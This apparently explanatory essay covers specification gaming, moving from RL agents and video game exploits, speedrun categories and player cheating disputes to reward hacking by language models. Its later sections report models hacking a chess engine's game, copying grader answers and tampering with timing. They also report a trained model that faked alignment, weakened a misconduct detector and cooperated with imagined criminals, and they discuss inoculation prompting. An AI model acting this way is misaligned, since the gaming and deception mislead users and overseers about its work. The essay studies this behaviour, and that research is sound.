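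This wouldn't have stopped the agents from leaving the battlefield. The theorem preserves the original reward, including any exploit it rewards. Handing the battle to the built-in opponent led to a win, which was what the reward measured. The NetHack agent would still have got 50 points for a hallucinated Oracle. The theorem can't correct a wrong goal either. If OpenAI had kept the score in CoastRunners and added a potential for progress round the course, circling the lagoon would have remained the better policy.

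It also concerns the best behaviour, which training doesn't always find. An agent with safe extra rewards can still settle into a poor habit early, like the agent that stayed near the target instead of learning to reach the exit.

### Patching a game and patching an environment

A researcher who finds an exploit can change the environment and train the agent again. Game designers also have to deal with players who complain about changes. A small balance update to Call of Duty: Black Ops II led to death threats against its design director, David Vonderhaar. Dota 2 players lobby for changes before a patch comes out.

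Developers have gained more power over which version of a game people play. Players once had to download patches themselves, but *Patches and Player Community* (2020) notes that Steam can now install them automatically. *Resisting the perpetual update* (2019) argues that updates have changed from a form of customer support into a tool for controlling how people play.

Speedrunners have reason to want old versions of a game, since a patch can remove a trick that a record depends on. Reed, who has written about speedrunning communities, says that they may require record attempts to use standard versions of a game or console. The version matters even in games that nobody patches any more. For example, the code execution trick in the original Super Mario Bros. needs the Japanese disk version. Some studios have deliberately kept exploits or consulted speedrunners during development, according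 to earlier research that Fujinuma and colleagues cite.

When researchers compare agents in a shared training environment such as the StarCraft challenge, a patch makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. Retraining can also be slow. Baker and colleagues' standard hide-and-seek agents needed 34 hours and about 132 million games just to reach the stage where hiders lock away the ramps.

Researchers may find it harder than game developers to notice problems. Players talk about their discoveries, and a crowd of players firing into a cave is easy to see. Foerster's team saw only a rising reward until they watched the agents play.

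Some environments have no faulty line of code to correct. Dharna and colleagues describe how Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs, or put out the fireballs as they formed. These movements did not work in the real game. The network's imitation was inaccurate in situations unlike those it had been trained on, so fixing it would probably mean training it on more of those situations.

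In another experiment from the same collection, people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and decided whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp from that angle. To fix this, the researchers changed what the judges saw, adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### Testing before release

It is better to find exploits before players or agents do, but there is an enormous amount to test. One developer in Truelove and colleagues' survey said that testing every action might be feasible, but testing every sequence of actions usually isn't. If a game offers 10 actions at each moment, there are 10 billion possible sequences of ten actions. A tester trying one sequence a second would need more than 300 years to get through them. A million players working at the same rate could do it in under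 three hours if they divided the sequences perfectly. Real players constantly repeat each other, but they far outnumber testers, which helps explain why they find faults that a studio missed.

AI agents could supply some of those numbers. The hide-and-seek agents found faults in their simulator without being told to look for them, though it took hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues also found that when the layout varied less, fewer strategies appeared, and hiders sometimes just ran about using boxes as shields. A studio that tested agents on one fixed level might therefore miss faults that a more varied test would reveal.

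Testers can also reveal hidden exploits by removing a restriction. Simulations of walking robots usually restart when the robot's body drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed this rule while looking for different ways of walking. The robot immediately fell over and learned to slide forward on its hips, with its feet rarely touching the ground.

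Recent game-playing agents have had modest results so far. Neither the 2025 Celeste experiment nor SpeedrunBench in 2026 reported a new glitch. But neither tested agents on an unreleased game, so we can't tell from them how many faults such agents would catch for a studio.

A testing agent also has to recognise a fault after causing one. Fujinuma and colleagues mention a 2024 test by Taesiri and colleagues in which models identify what is wrong with a picture from a game. This suits visible faults, such as a character stuck in a wall, but an exploit may look normal on screen and show up only as an unusually good result. If a studio rewarded its testing agents for winning, the StarCraft agents that walked off the battlefield would have passed. The studio would need another check, such as how much of the fighting the agents had done themselves.

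## When do players count an exploit as fair play and when as cheating?

Studios decide which exploits to patch, but players also judge each other's, and they often disagree. The philosopher Bernard Suits gave a well-known account of what it means to accept a game's rules in *The Grasshopper*, a dialogue based on Aesop's idle insect. He described playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Reiland, in *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, sets out the full definition, which has three parts:

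1. The player tries to bring about a specific state of affairs, which people can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, it is a ball in a hole.
2. The rules forbid efficient ways of doing this in favour of less efficient ones. Golfers can't carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
3. The player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible.

In a speedrun, the goal is usually to make the credits appear on the screen. Editing the game's memory directly would be the efficient way to do this, but speedrunners forbid it. The code execution trick in The Lost Levels also changes memory, but the player has to do it with enemies, fireballs and two controllers, and on Suits's account that inefficiency makes the run a game.

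Suits also described three kinds of people who can ruin a game for others. As The Marginalian (2026) summarises them, triflers recognise the rules but not the goal, cheats recognise the goal but not the rules, and spoilsports recognise neither. In a running race, a trifler might stay in the correct lane but stop to admire the view, a cheat might cut across the grass, and a spoilsport might sit down in front of the other runners. The same categories apply to video game players.

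| What the player does | Pursues the goal? | Accepts the rules? | Suits's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a glitch that the category permits | Yes | Yes | Player |
| Uses a glitch that the category forbids | Yes | No | Cheat |
| Alters the software to get better odds | Yes | No | Cheat |
| Wanders round the first level and never tries to finish | No | Yes | Trifler |
| Switches off an opponent's console | No | No | Spoilsport |

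The first two players might press exactly the same buttons and differ only in the rules they have agreed to, so we can't identify a cheat just by watching the screen. Similarly, a person who circled the lagoon in CoastRunners would be a trifler if the goal were to finish the race, but a serious player if the goal were to score points.

The scheme has no category for someone who recognises both the goal and the rules but breaks a rule without knowing it. The players in two of the best-known disputes said this had happened to them.

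### How speedrunners write their own rules

Speedrunners deal with many of these problems by stating in advance what they want. The most common category is any%, which Cook and colleagues describe as reaching the end by any means. The end is usually the credits or the last moment when the player has control. A 100% run usually also requires most of the optional objectives, which in Super Metroid means collecting every item. A "No Out Of Bounds" category forbids techniques that take the player outside the intended play area.

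These categories serve the same purpose as some patches. A developer can repair faulty walls to stop players from going through them, whereas a speedrunning community can leave the walls as they are and disqualify anyone who does so. The community can also have one category that allows the exploit and another that bans it. Super Mario 64 has categories for 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars. A 120-star run collects every star. The game normally requires 70 to reach the final boss, and the 16, 1 and 0 star categories depend on glitches that bypass this requirement.

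One person can invent a category, but it usually becomes official only when several runners want to compete in it. Minecraft, which builds a new random world for each game, has a category called "Any% Random Seed Glitchless", in which players have to finish the game without glitches in a world that nobody chose beforehand. In other categories, everyone plays the same world, so players can plan together and luck matters less.

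Any% has rules, although it may sound like a game without them. Runners still have to start the original game and control it by permitted means. If they could bring up the credits in any way they liked, the fastest method would be to play a video of them. *The Rules of the Game*, an excerpt from Suits's *The Grasshopper*, uses a story about two retired generals to explore whether a game without rules is possible.

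Players disagree about whether "any means" should include code execution. The Gold Split reported in 2025 that some players regard it as the holy grail of speedrunning, while others would rather keep it off the leaderboards. It is often the fastest way to reach the credits, which is the goal of any%, but it can also replace most of the play that attracted people to the game.

The Lost Levels trick removed only part of the last level, so it was a mild case. Even so, The Gold Split expected the community to divide the category, either by leaving code execution in any% and creating a new category without it, or by banning it from any% and giving it its own category. Both groups would have somewhere to compete under either option, but any% is usually the main category, so the decision would also determine which kind of run most people think of as the game's record.

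Players who want to keep code execution out can do so by agreement, since everyone who runs a glitchless category has chosen the same restriction. This distinguishes them from Sirlin's scrubs, who call throws "cheap" when they lose to them and so hold opponents to a rule those opponents never accepted. *Good Grasshopping and the Avoidance of Game-Spoiling* (2008) counts changing the game and handicapping oneself as forms of good sportsmanship, and discusses whether Suits's Grasshopper would approve of them.

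### The guild that rebuilt the platform

Raiding guilds in World of Warcraft have no such list of categories. They compete to be first to kill each new boss, in a game whose owner can change the rules or punish players afterwards. Ensidia, a leading European guild, killed the Lich King in the 25-player version of the fight on 3 February 2010, the day it became available.

Much of the difficulty comes from the platform. Engadget's *Thoughts on the Ensidia ban* (2010) explains that the edges crumble during the fight. Creatures called Val'kyr then pick up three players at a time, carry them to the edge and drop them to their deaths unless the group kills the Val'kyr first. Standing in the middle gives the group more time to do this. But the Lich King also creates a pool of damaging magic under one player, and the pool grows whenever anyone touches it, so everybody has to scatter.

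One of Ensidia's players used Saronite Bombs, explosives that many serious players threw for a little extra damage. A bug made the bombs rebuild the platform, which gave the group more room to avoid the pool and meant that the Val'kyr now dropped people onto solid ground. Ensidia said openly that it no longer had to attack the Val'kyr.

Blizzard, the game's developer, disabled the part of the bombs' damage that was causing the fault. It then suspended the raiders for 72 hours and took away their loot and achievements. Karius (2010) copied the suspension notice to a German forum in *Muqq Ensidida wurde gebannt hier sein Blogeintrag*. The notice describes the offence as abusing glitches "with intent to exploit or cheat". Muqq, the player who received it, replied that it was a joke to ban people "when they do not know what's causing the bugs", and said he was leaving the game.

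The evidence about intent is mixed. According to Blizzard Watch's *WoW Archivist* (2017), the guild's combat logs supported its claim that the bombs were part of a player's normal routine. But the guild first said that nobody had connected the fault with the bombs because it had occurred on every attempt, while three members later said that it had occurred only on some attempts.

Engadget's writer found it hard to believe that such skilled players couldn't find the cause. They had already beaten the 10-player version, where the fault didn't occur, so they knew the platform wasn't supposed to come back. The writer also argued that other top guilds were probably using the bombs, yet none had reported the fault, so triggering it might have required a precise action. That argument is weaker because nobody had published how the fault worked. The guild's statements show that it noticed something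 was wrong and carried on, but they don't show that anybody threw a bomb to repair the platform.

In 2019 Blizzard banned World of Warcraft Classic players who had made dungeon enemies reappear endlessly. GamesRadar+'s *After banning several WoW Classic players for layering exploits* quotes a Blizzard community manager, who wrote, "The key factor here is intent." The company considered whether players had deliberately caused the glitch and whether they had done so to benefit from it. The banned players had needed to do "Very Weird Stuff" repeatedly to cause it.

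In 2025, however, Blizzard punished players for taking advantage of its own mistake. It had opened a raid too early, and some players went in and killed a boss. Kaluzinski reports in *Blizzard punished players for its own mistake* that the company suspended them for a few hours, long enough to keep them out of the race to finish the raid first. Blizzard said that the early opening was clearly unintended and that nobody should gain an advantage from it. By that standard, Ensidia could lose its kill whether or not it knew about the bombs.

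Paragon, a rival guild, got the official first kill. Years later, Blizzard added a joke about the affair to the game. According to Mein-MMO's *Once the guild Ensidia was banned, now they are honored in WoW*, players earn an achievement named "Clever Use of Mechanical Explosives" for killing a mushroom called the Lichen King with a special bomb.

### Dream's luck

Ensidia encountered a fault in the same game everyone else played, but the popular YouTuber Dream was playing a game that differed from other players'. In October 2020 he streamed a series of attempts at Minecraft's Any% Random Seed Glitchless category, and viewers noticed that he was very lucky.

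To finish Minecraft, a player needs up to 12 objects called eyes of ender, which are made from ender pearls and blaze rods. The fastest way to get pearls is to trade gold with creatures called piglins, which give a random item in return and have a 20 in 423 chance (about 4.7 percent) of giving pearls. Creatures called blazes drop a rod half the time when killed. *Dream Investigation Results* (2020), the report by the Minecraft Speedrunning Team's moderators, counted pearl trades and rod drops over six consecutive streams.

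| | Attempts | Expected successes | Dream's successes | Chance of doing at least this well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades for pearls | 262 | 12.4 | 42 | 1 in 177 billion |
| Blazes killed | 305 | 152.5 | 211 | 1 in 114 billion |

The last column comes from the binomial distribution. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of k or more successes is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

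where C(n, i) is the number of ways to arrange i successes among n attempts.

These figures exaggerate the case against Dream, because people had picked out his streams for looking lucky. If one person tosses a coin ten times, the chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024. If 1,000 people do it, the chance that at least one of them gets ten heads is about 62 percent. It would be unfair to find that person and announce that the odds were 1 in 1,024. In general, if a result has probability p and an investigator can look in m independent places, the chance of finding it somewhere is

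1 − (1 − p)ᵐ,

which is close to m × p when p is tiny.

The moderators therefore imagined a dishonest investigator, Shifty Sam, who wants to make Dream look as guilty as possible. Their calculation had five steps. Four are adjustments in Dream's favour, and the step that combines pearls with rods counts against him:

1. Sam checks the odds after every trade and stops counting when they look worst. Allowing for this roughly doubles the probability for pearls, to 1.22 × 10⁻¹¹. The same correction for blaze rods gives 4.72 × 10⁻¹¹.
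2. Sam reports the luckiest unbroken sequence of streams. Dream had made 11 streams, which contain 11 × 12 / 2 = 66 such sequences, so the probability for pearls rises to 8.04 × 10⁻¹⁰.
3. Sam looks through 1,000 speedrunners and picks the luckiest. This gives 8.04 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1.2 million.
4. The moderators then combined the results for pearls and rods by a standard technique, Fisher's method. If q is the product of the two probabilities, the combined figure is q(1 − ln q), which is about 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁵. This is far lower than either figure alone, because Dream was lucky with both.
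5. Sam could have looked at other kinds of luck. The moderators allowed for ten, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 ways to choose a first and a second. Multiplying by 90 gives 1.33 × 10⁻¹³, or about 1 in 7.5 trillion.

They didn't apply the second and third adjustments to blaze rods because they had examined the rods only in streams they had already chosen because of the pearls.

The final figure is an upper limit on the chance that anyone in the community would ever have luck like Dream's. It is not the probability that he was innocent, which also depends on how likely the alternatives were. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone in the community had altered the game this way, that would still be about 7.5 million times as likely as honest luck on this scale.

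A fault in Minecraft's random numbers could also have explained Dream's luck. The moderators read the code and found that trades and blaze drops get their random numbers in separate ways. A fault would have had to affect both, always in Dream's favour, over six streams, without affecting other leading runners.

Dream hired an anonymous astrophysicist, who wrote a rebuttal. Smith reports in *Dream’s report on cheating accusations rejected by Minecraft Speedrunning team* that the moderators rejected the rebuttal and said Dream could not have got those drops legitimately. Much of the technical argument was about when runners stop trading. They stop once they have enough pearls, so every successful run ends on good luck, which might seem to inflate the total.

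In a comment on *Dream Investigation Results* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog about the report, one reader explained why it doesn't. The moderators had pooled all the runs, including the failed ones. Suppose you toss a coin and take a break after every head. The breaks don't change the share of heads, because the next toss is as fair as the last one. Only the decision to stop for good can bias the total, and the first adjustment had covered that. Other readers said that even the rebuttal's estimate of the odds was between one in a million and one in 10 million. Gelman had not looked into the case.

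On 30 May 2021 Dream admitted that he had used a "disallowed modification" during about six streams. Kotaku Australia reports that he called it an accident and said the changes were included by a developer he had hired to make software for his videos. The statistics were strong evidence that the odds in his game were wrong, but they couldn't show whether he knew this.

### Invalid results and guilty players

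Dream's explanation made no difference to his record. PC Gamer's *Minecraft speedrunner Dream admits to accidentally cheating in record-setting run* reports that the moderators had already disallowed the run. They didn't need to prove that he had cheated in Suits's sense, because runs with different odds can't be compared, whatever the runner believed. Engadget similarly argued that letting Ensidia's kill stand would have given one guild a head start over all the others. The guild's suspension was a separate matter that depended on what the players knew.

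Players also disagree about what cheating is. Game scholar Mia Consalvo interviewed people about it for her 2007 book *Cheating*, and their answers fell into roughly three groups. The strictest group considered any outside help cheating, including a printed guide. Others accepted guides but objected to altering the game's code or using cheat codes. A third group thought a person could cheat only another player, so nothing done alone would count.

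Dream's runs fail all three tests because altered software gave him an advantage over other runners. Ensidia's kill is harder to judge. The guild passes the second test because it didn't alter the code, but other guilds were racing for the same title, which counts against it on the third. A player who used the bombs the same way, with no rival and no title to win, would have wronged nobody under the third test.

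### When people use loopholes

Ensidia's critics assumed that the guild had understood what Blizzard wanted and found a way round it. Psychologists have studied this kind of behaviour in families. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, by Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues, describes people who exploit a loophole as understanding what somebody means but choosing another possible reading. For example, a child told to "stop kicking that chair" might start kicking the table. The paper cautions that AI systems may only appear to exploit loopholes in this way.

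Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, asked 260 parents about 425 children. The parents reported that loopholes were common and varied in everyday life. The researchers think people use loopholes when their goals conflict with someone else's but they are under pressure to cooperate. Bridgers told Scientific American (*Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*) that sometimes people don't want to cooperate, but "it might feel risky to outright refuse".

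Suppose the child would lose 5 points by stopping, because the fun would end, 8 by refusing, because of the trouble that would follow, and 3 by using the loophole. The child will use the loophole. If stopping lost no points, the child would stop, and if refusing lost none, the child wouldn't need a clever excuse. If the parent punished the loophole as severely as a refusal, either would lose 8 points, and the child would do better to stop.

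The idea therefore depends on loopholes getting people into less trouble than open refusal. *Loopholes*, another account of the work, reports that adults judged that they do, and that children between four and ten increasingly made the same distinction as they got older. This roughly fits the parents' reports that loopholes first appeared at around five or six.

In another experiment, according to the science site BOLD, researchers asked 50 children aged five to nine to help a child in a story be "a little tricky or sneaky" about a parent's request. The older children came up with more loopholes. This suggests that the skill of finding loopholes develops with age, since all the children had been asked to be tricky, whether or not they wanted to disobey.

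The survey depends on parents' memories, and parents may remember the funny cases best. The leniency also has limits, since Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) found in *Skirting the Sacred* that people judge an intentional misunderstanding more harshly when it involves a moral violation. A guild racing strangers for a title is also very different from a child responding to a parent, so we can't assume that players judge exploits by the same standards. But the accusation against Ensidia fits the situation that Bridgers and colleagues describe. The guild badly wanted the kill and couldn't openly ignore Blizzard's rules, so Bridgers and colleagues would predict an excuse like a bomb that might pass for ordinary play.

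### Is a permitted glitch specification gaming?

A speedrunner who uses a glitch in a category that permits it isn't in that situation, because the community knows about the glitch and has asked to see the fastest run that includes it. The runner has no conflicting goal to hide or unwelcome request to get round. On this view, the run isn't specification gaming, because it meets the wording of the objective and also gives the community what it wanted. If OpenAI had wanted the most points by any means, the boat in the lagoon would also have been a good solution.

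One argument for calling code execution gaming is that it bypasses what the game's designers intended. The programmers of The Lost Levels put an axe at the end of the last level and expected players to reach it, and the credits were a sign that somebody had. A player who uses code execution gets the credits without reaching the axe, much as the NetHack agent got its 50 points without finding the Oracle.

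The run may even defeat the speedrunners' own intentions. The people who defined any% as reaching the end by any means had particular games and tricks in mind, and many of them loved the running and jumping. Time to the credits was a convenient proxy for skill at those things. If someone finds a way to skip most of the game, the new record satisfies the definition but may leave those players with a contest they don't want to enter.

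For an established category, the first answer seems right. Runners who finish Super Mario 64 with 0 stars are doing what the category asks, regardless of what Nintendo intended. The second answer is more convincing when a trick is new and the rule writers hadn't imagined it. Their reaction provides some evidence, because keeping the trick in the category means they accept it as a solution, while banning it means they admit their wording missed something.

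That evidence isn't always clear, because communities also create categories just to have more ways to compete. Members of a community may also disagree about what they want. When some think code execution is the best thing that can happen to a game and others want it off the leaderboards, there may be no single intention for the runner to go against.

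## Do language models know when they are gaming a task?

The boat in CoastRunners had no information about what its designers wanted except the points it received. A language model can read its instructions and usually describe what the person who wrote them wanted, so ignorance is a less convincing explanation when it cheats.

In early 2025, Palisade Research told seven language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any of them or any person. The models could write out their thoughts before each move and had access to the computer system that ran the game. According to TIME, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 37 percent of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 percent, both without any hint from the researchers. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 percent of trials, or about one in six of its hacking attempts. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5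 Sonnet, tried only after the researchers told them that normal play would fail. OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini didn't hack at all.

Fortune (2025) described both o1-preview and R1 as quick to cheat, but that seems too strong for R1, which tried to cheat in one trial out of nine. The rates are also approximate, partly because companies change their models without notice. In early tests o1-preview hacked more often, and the researchers left those tests out after the rate dropped. R1's service was so overloaded that the researchers couldn't give the model as much time to think.

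When o1-preview was losing one game, it wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". This looks like the way children use loopholes, since the model mentioned the ordinary reading of the request and then acted on another. It also looks like a speedrunner deciding that the category is any%. But the researchers had set a task that the model had almost no chance of completing by playing honestly, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would choose such a reading when it could win fairly.

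### Asking the model afterwards

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. Its program instead looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and interfered with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted.

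How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks and in about 30 percent on another. On one task in the second set, it eventually cheated in every run. The model could see the whole scoring program in the second set, which may have made cheating easier to think of, but those tasks may also have been harder.

METR also tried adding instructions to one of the tasks and ran the model 20 times with each. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

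| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Please do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Please do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

These differences are small enough to be chance. If the true cheating rate were 80 percent whatever the instruction, the number of cheating runs out of 20 would average 16, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.8. Counts of 14 and 19 are both within two standard deviations of that average. The experiment therefore doesn't show that asking for the intended method increased cheating, but it does show that the model still cheated most of the time after a plain request not to.

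METR suggests that a model might treat its tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. If so, o3 would resemble a speedrunner who knows that the game's designer would dislike a trick but believes the category allows it. This explanation is harder to defend for runs in which the instructions prohibited cheating.

METR knows of only one human tester who cheated on its tasks in the way the models do, even though it pays testers more for better scores, which gives them a reason to cheat too. People can cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally catches them doing that. It acknowledges that they might cheat more like the models if they didn't have those simpler methods.

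### Rates in 2026

METR found most of this cheating while measuring something else, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) was designed to measure it. The benchmark gave 13 models practical computing tasks that had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts, as many real testing systems do. In one task, the model had to find the ID numbers of certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, and the intended solution took about eight steps. In one run, o3 found a file that contained the answers and copied them in two steps. The file belonged to the grader, but the instructions didn't mention it, so o3 broke only an implicit rule.

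Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. At the high end, o3 took them 11.8 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9 percent. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design as R1-Zero and first learned from the same text, took them only 0.6 percent of the time. After that shared stage, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks, and the 95 percent confidence intervals (0.1 to 2.6 percent for V3 and 10.0 to 18.5 percent for R1-Zero) don't overlap.

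Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to cheat, but Thaman is cautious about that conclusion because R1-Zero and V3 differ in everything DeepSeek did after the stage they share. V3's training examples may have taught it some restraint that R1-Zero never learned. The Claude 4.5 models also had some reinforcement learning as part of their broader training, so the method doesn't inevitably produce a high rate of cheating.

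Thaman then made the tasks harder without changing the shortcuts. The typical honest solution went from 12 steps to 23, and the rate of cheating rose for all 13 models, including Sonnet 4.5 (to 1.8 percent) and Opus 4.5 (to 1.2 percent). The increases for those two could be due to chance, but an increase in every model is unlikely to be.

A simple calculation suggests why difficulty might matter. Suppose each step goes right 98 percent of the time. The chances of finishing without a mistake are

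12 honest steps: 0.98¹² ≈ 78 percent

23 honest steps: 0.98²³ ≈ 63 percent

2 steps of a shortcut: 0.98² ≈ 96 percent.

The shortcut's advantage grows from about 18 percentage points to 33, although the shortcut hasn't changed. Training that rewards only the result would favour the shortcut more strongly on the harder task.

The models often cheated on work they could have done honestly. When Thaman closed off the shortcuts, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, but the success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

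Some later figures are much higher, though they come from different tests and can't be compared directly. Rogero reports that METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at tasks in an early version of one test. Cursor, a programming software company, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to solve a set of programming problems. The reviewer judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on tests. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

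### One model with three scores

Cheating can also make it hard to measure a model's ability. METR summarises ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test or used a strategy that the task ruled out. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

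| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It completes 40 and fails 40 without cheating, and gets the right result on the other 20 by cheating. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the cheating runs are left out (40 out of 80) and 60 percent if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50 percent, so these tasks are longer than its time horizon under the first rule, equal to it under the second and shorter under the third.

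METR had three ways to judge the same set of runs. Choosing between these rules is like choosing a speedrun category, since the same speedrun can be a record in one category and invalid in another.

Speedrunners can keep as many categories as they like, because each is a contest that somebody wants to enter, but METR was trying to estimate a single ability, and each of its rules for scoring cheats may distort the estimate. Counting cheats as failures denies the model credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for tasks it may have been unable to do. Leaving the cheats out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR needed most.

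METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other test results, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### When permission changes what a model learns

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about ways to manipulate its rewards, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. In tests on other situations, it also considered harmful goals and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the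 researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misconduct.

The researchers also found that the model reasoned about pretending to share its developers' values in 50 percent of its responses, even to simple questions such as "What are your goals?", according to *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, a forum post that quotes Anthropic's announcement. Further training with human feedback improved the model's behaviour in conversation but not in programming.

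In some training runs, the researchers added a line to the instructions asking the model to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand their training environments. The model still learned to cheat, but its other misconduct fell to the level of a model that had never learned to. A milder line, which said only that the task was to make the grading program pass, worked just as well. The Decoder reports that models trained with strict warnings against cheating still learned to cheat and showed the most misconduct.

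Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. It prefers the milder wording because the explicit request also teaches a model to cheat more often.

Anthropic explains the result by comparing it to the party game Mafia, in which some players secretly take the part of killers and lie about it to the rest. If a friend lies to you during the game, you learn almost nothing about how honest they are. We can put this in terms of probability. After someone lies, the odds that they are a dishonest person are

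new odds = old odds × P(lie, if dishonest) / P(lie, if honest).

Suppose one acquaintance in ten is dishonest, so the odds of dishonesty are 1 to 9. On an ordinary occasion, a dishonest person lies half the time and an honest one 5 percent of the time. A lie then multiplies the odds by 10, making them 10 to 9, and raises the probability that the person is dishonest from 10 percent to about 53 percent. In Mafia, honest and dishonest people are equally likely to lie when they draw the killer's part, so a lie multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 10 percent.

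To apply this to training, we have to assume that rewarding a behaviour pushes the model towards the sort of character who would behave that way. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mention an interpretation of this kind in *Conditional misalignment*. A character who cheats despite a warning probably disregards rules in general, but an obedient one might cheat when asked to. That would explain why permission helped and warnings did harm.

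### Testing the comparison with Mafia

If the comparison is right, a model that already believes cheating is acceptable should also be protected, just as a person who knows the rules of Mafia doesn't need to hear them again before each lie. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download and retrain. They first trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, even when the researchers argued with it, and judged its own cheating more favourably.

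They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program would fail and cheating would earn reward. Their misconduct score was the average of ten measures. Eight came from simulated conversations, one from a scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and one from a scenario where it could frame a colleague.

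The documents didn't protect the model. The model that approved of cheating became worse, with runs ending at scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without the documents. Permission in the instructions did work, keeping scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents couldn't undo a link between cheating and other misconduct that the model had learned from ordinary text. Similar documents could create a new link. When the documents described reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge actions by their consequences, a model that then learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. The study used one model and one set of problems, so a larger collection of documents or a different model might give a different result.

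Permitting cheating in the instructions may work for a simpler reason than the one in the Mafia comparison. A model that cheats with permission is still following its instructions, so training doesn't reward disobedience. Rogero gives roughly this explanation. It would also explain why the documents failed, since they changed how the model described cheating but not the instructions it had during training.

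The effect can also depend more on the wording of the instructions than on their meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on examples of bad behaviour, such as obvious lies, with a line that made the behaviour acceptable. The models passed the usual tests but misbehaved again when their instructions resembled that line, even if the new instructions meant the opposite. This differs from how people treat a game like Mafia, where a player who lies well doesn't start lying to friends when told that the game is over.

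This problem was smaller when the models learned from their own answers or when the examples included reasoning, both of which are closer to Anthropic's training. But Dubiński and colleagues trained on fixed examples and didn't test reinforcement learning. Permission also may not help reliably. According to Jose and Stastny, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment on other models and found no measurable benefit.

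### Is it specification gaming if the user said not to?

Anthropic's model received reward for cheating, so it was reward hacking in the original sense. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests. METR still calls o3's behavior reward hacking because this broader usage has become common, and it regards the cheating as evidence of a habit that o3 learned in training.

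Some researchers object to calling this specification gaming. The boat in CoastRunners scored highly on the objective its designers had written. But if a user asks a model to repair a program without cheating, and it deletes the tests that the program fails, they argue that it has done the opposite of what its specification required. Others reply that the scoring program is also a specification, and that the model satisfies it.

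The cases differ in which of the two the model satisfies.

| Case | Follows the written request? | Raises the score? |
|---|---|---|
| The boat circles the lagoon | It had no written request | Yes |
| o1-preview, told to win, hacks the chess game | Arguably | Yes, if the hack works |
| o3 copies the answers from the grader's file | By its wording, yes | Yes |
| o3 cheats after a request not to | No | Yes, if the cheat works |
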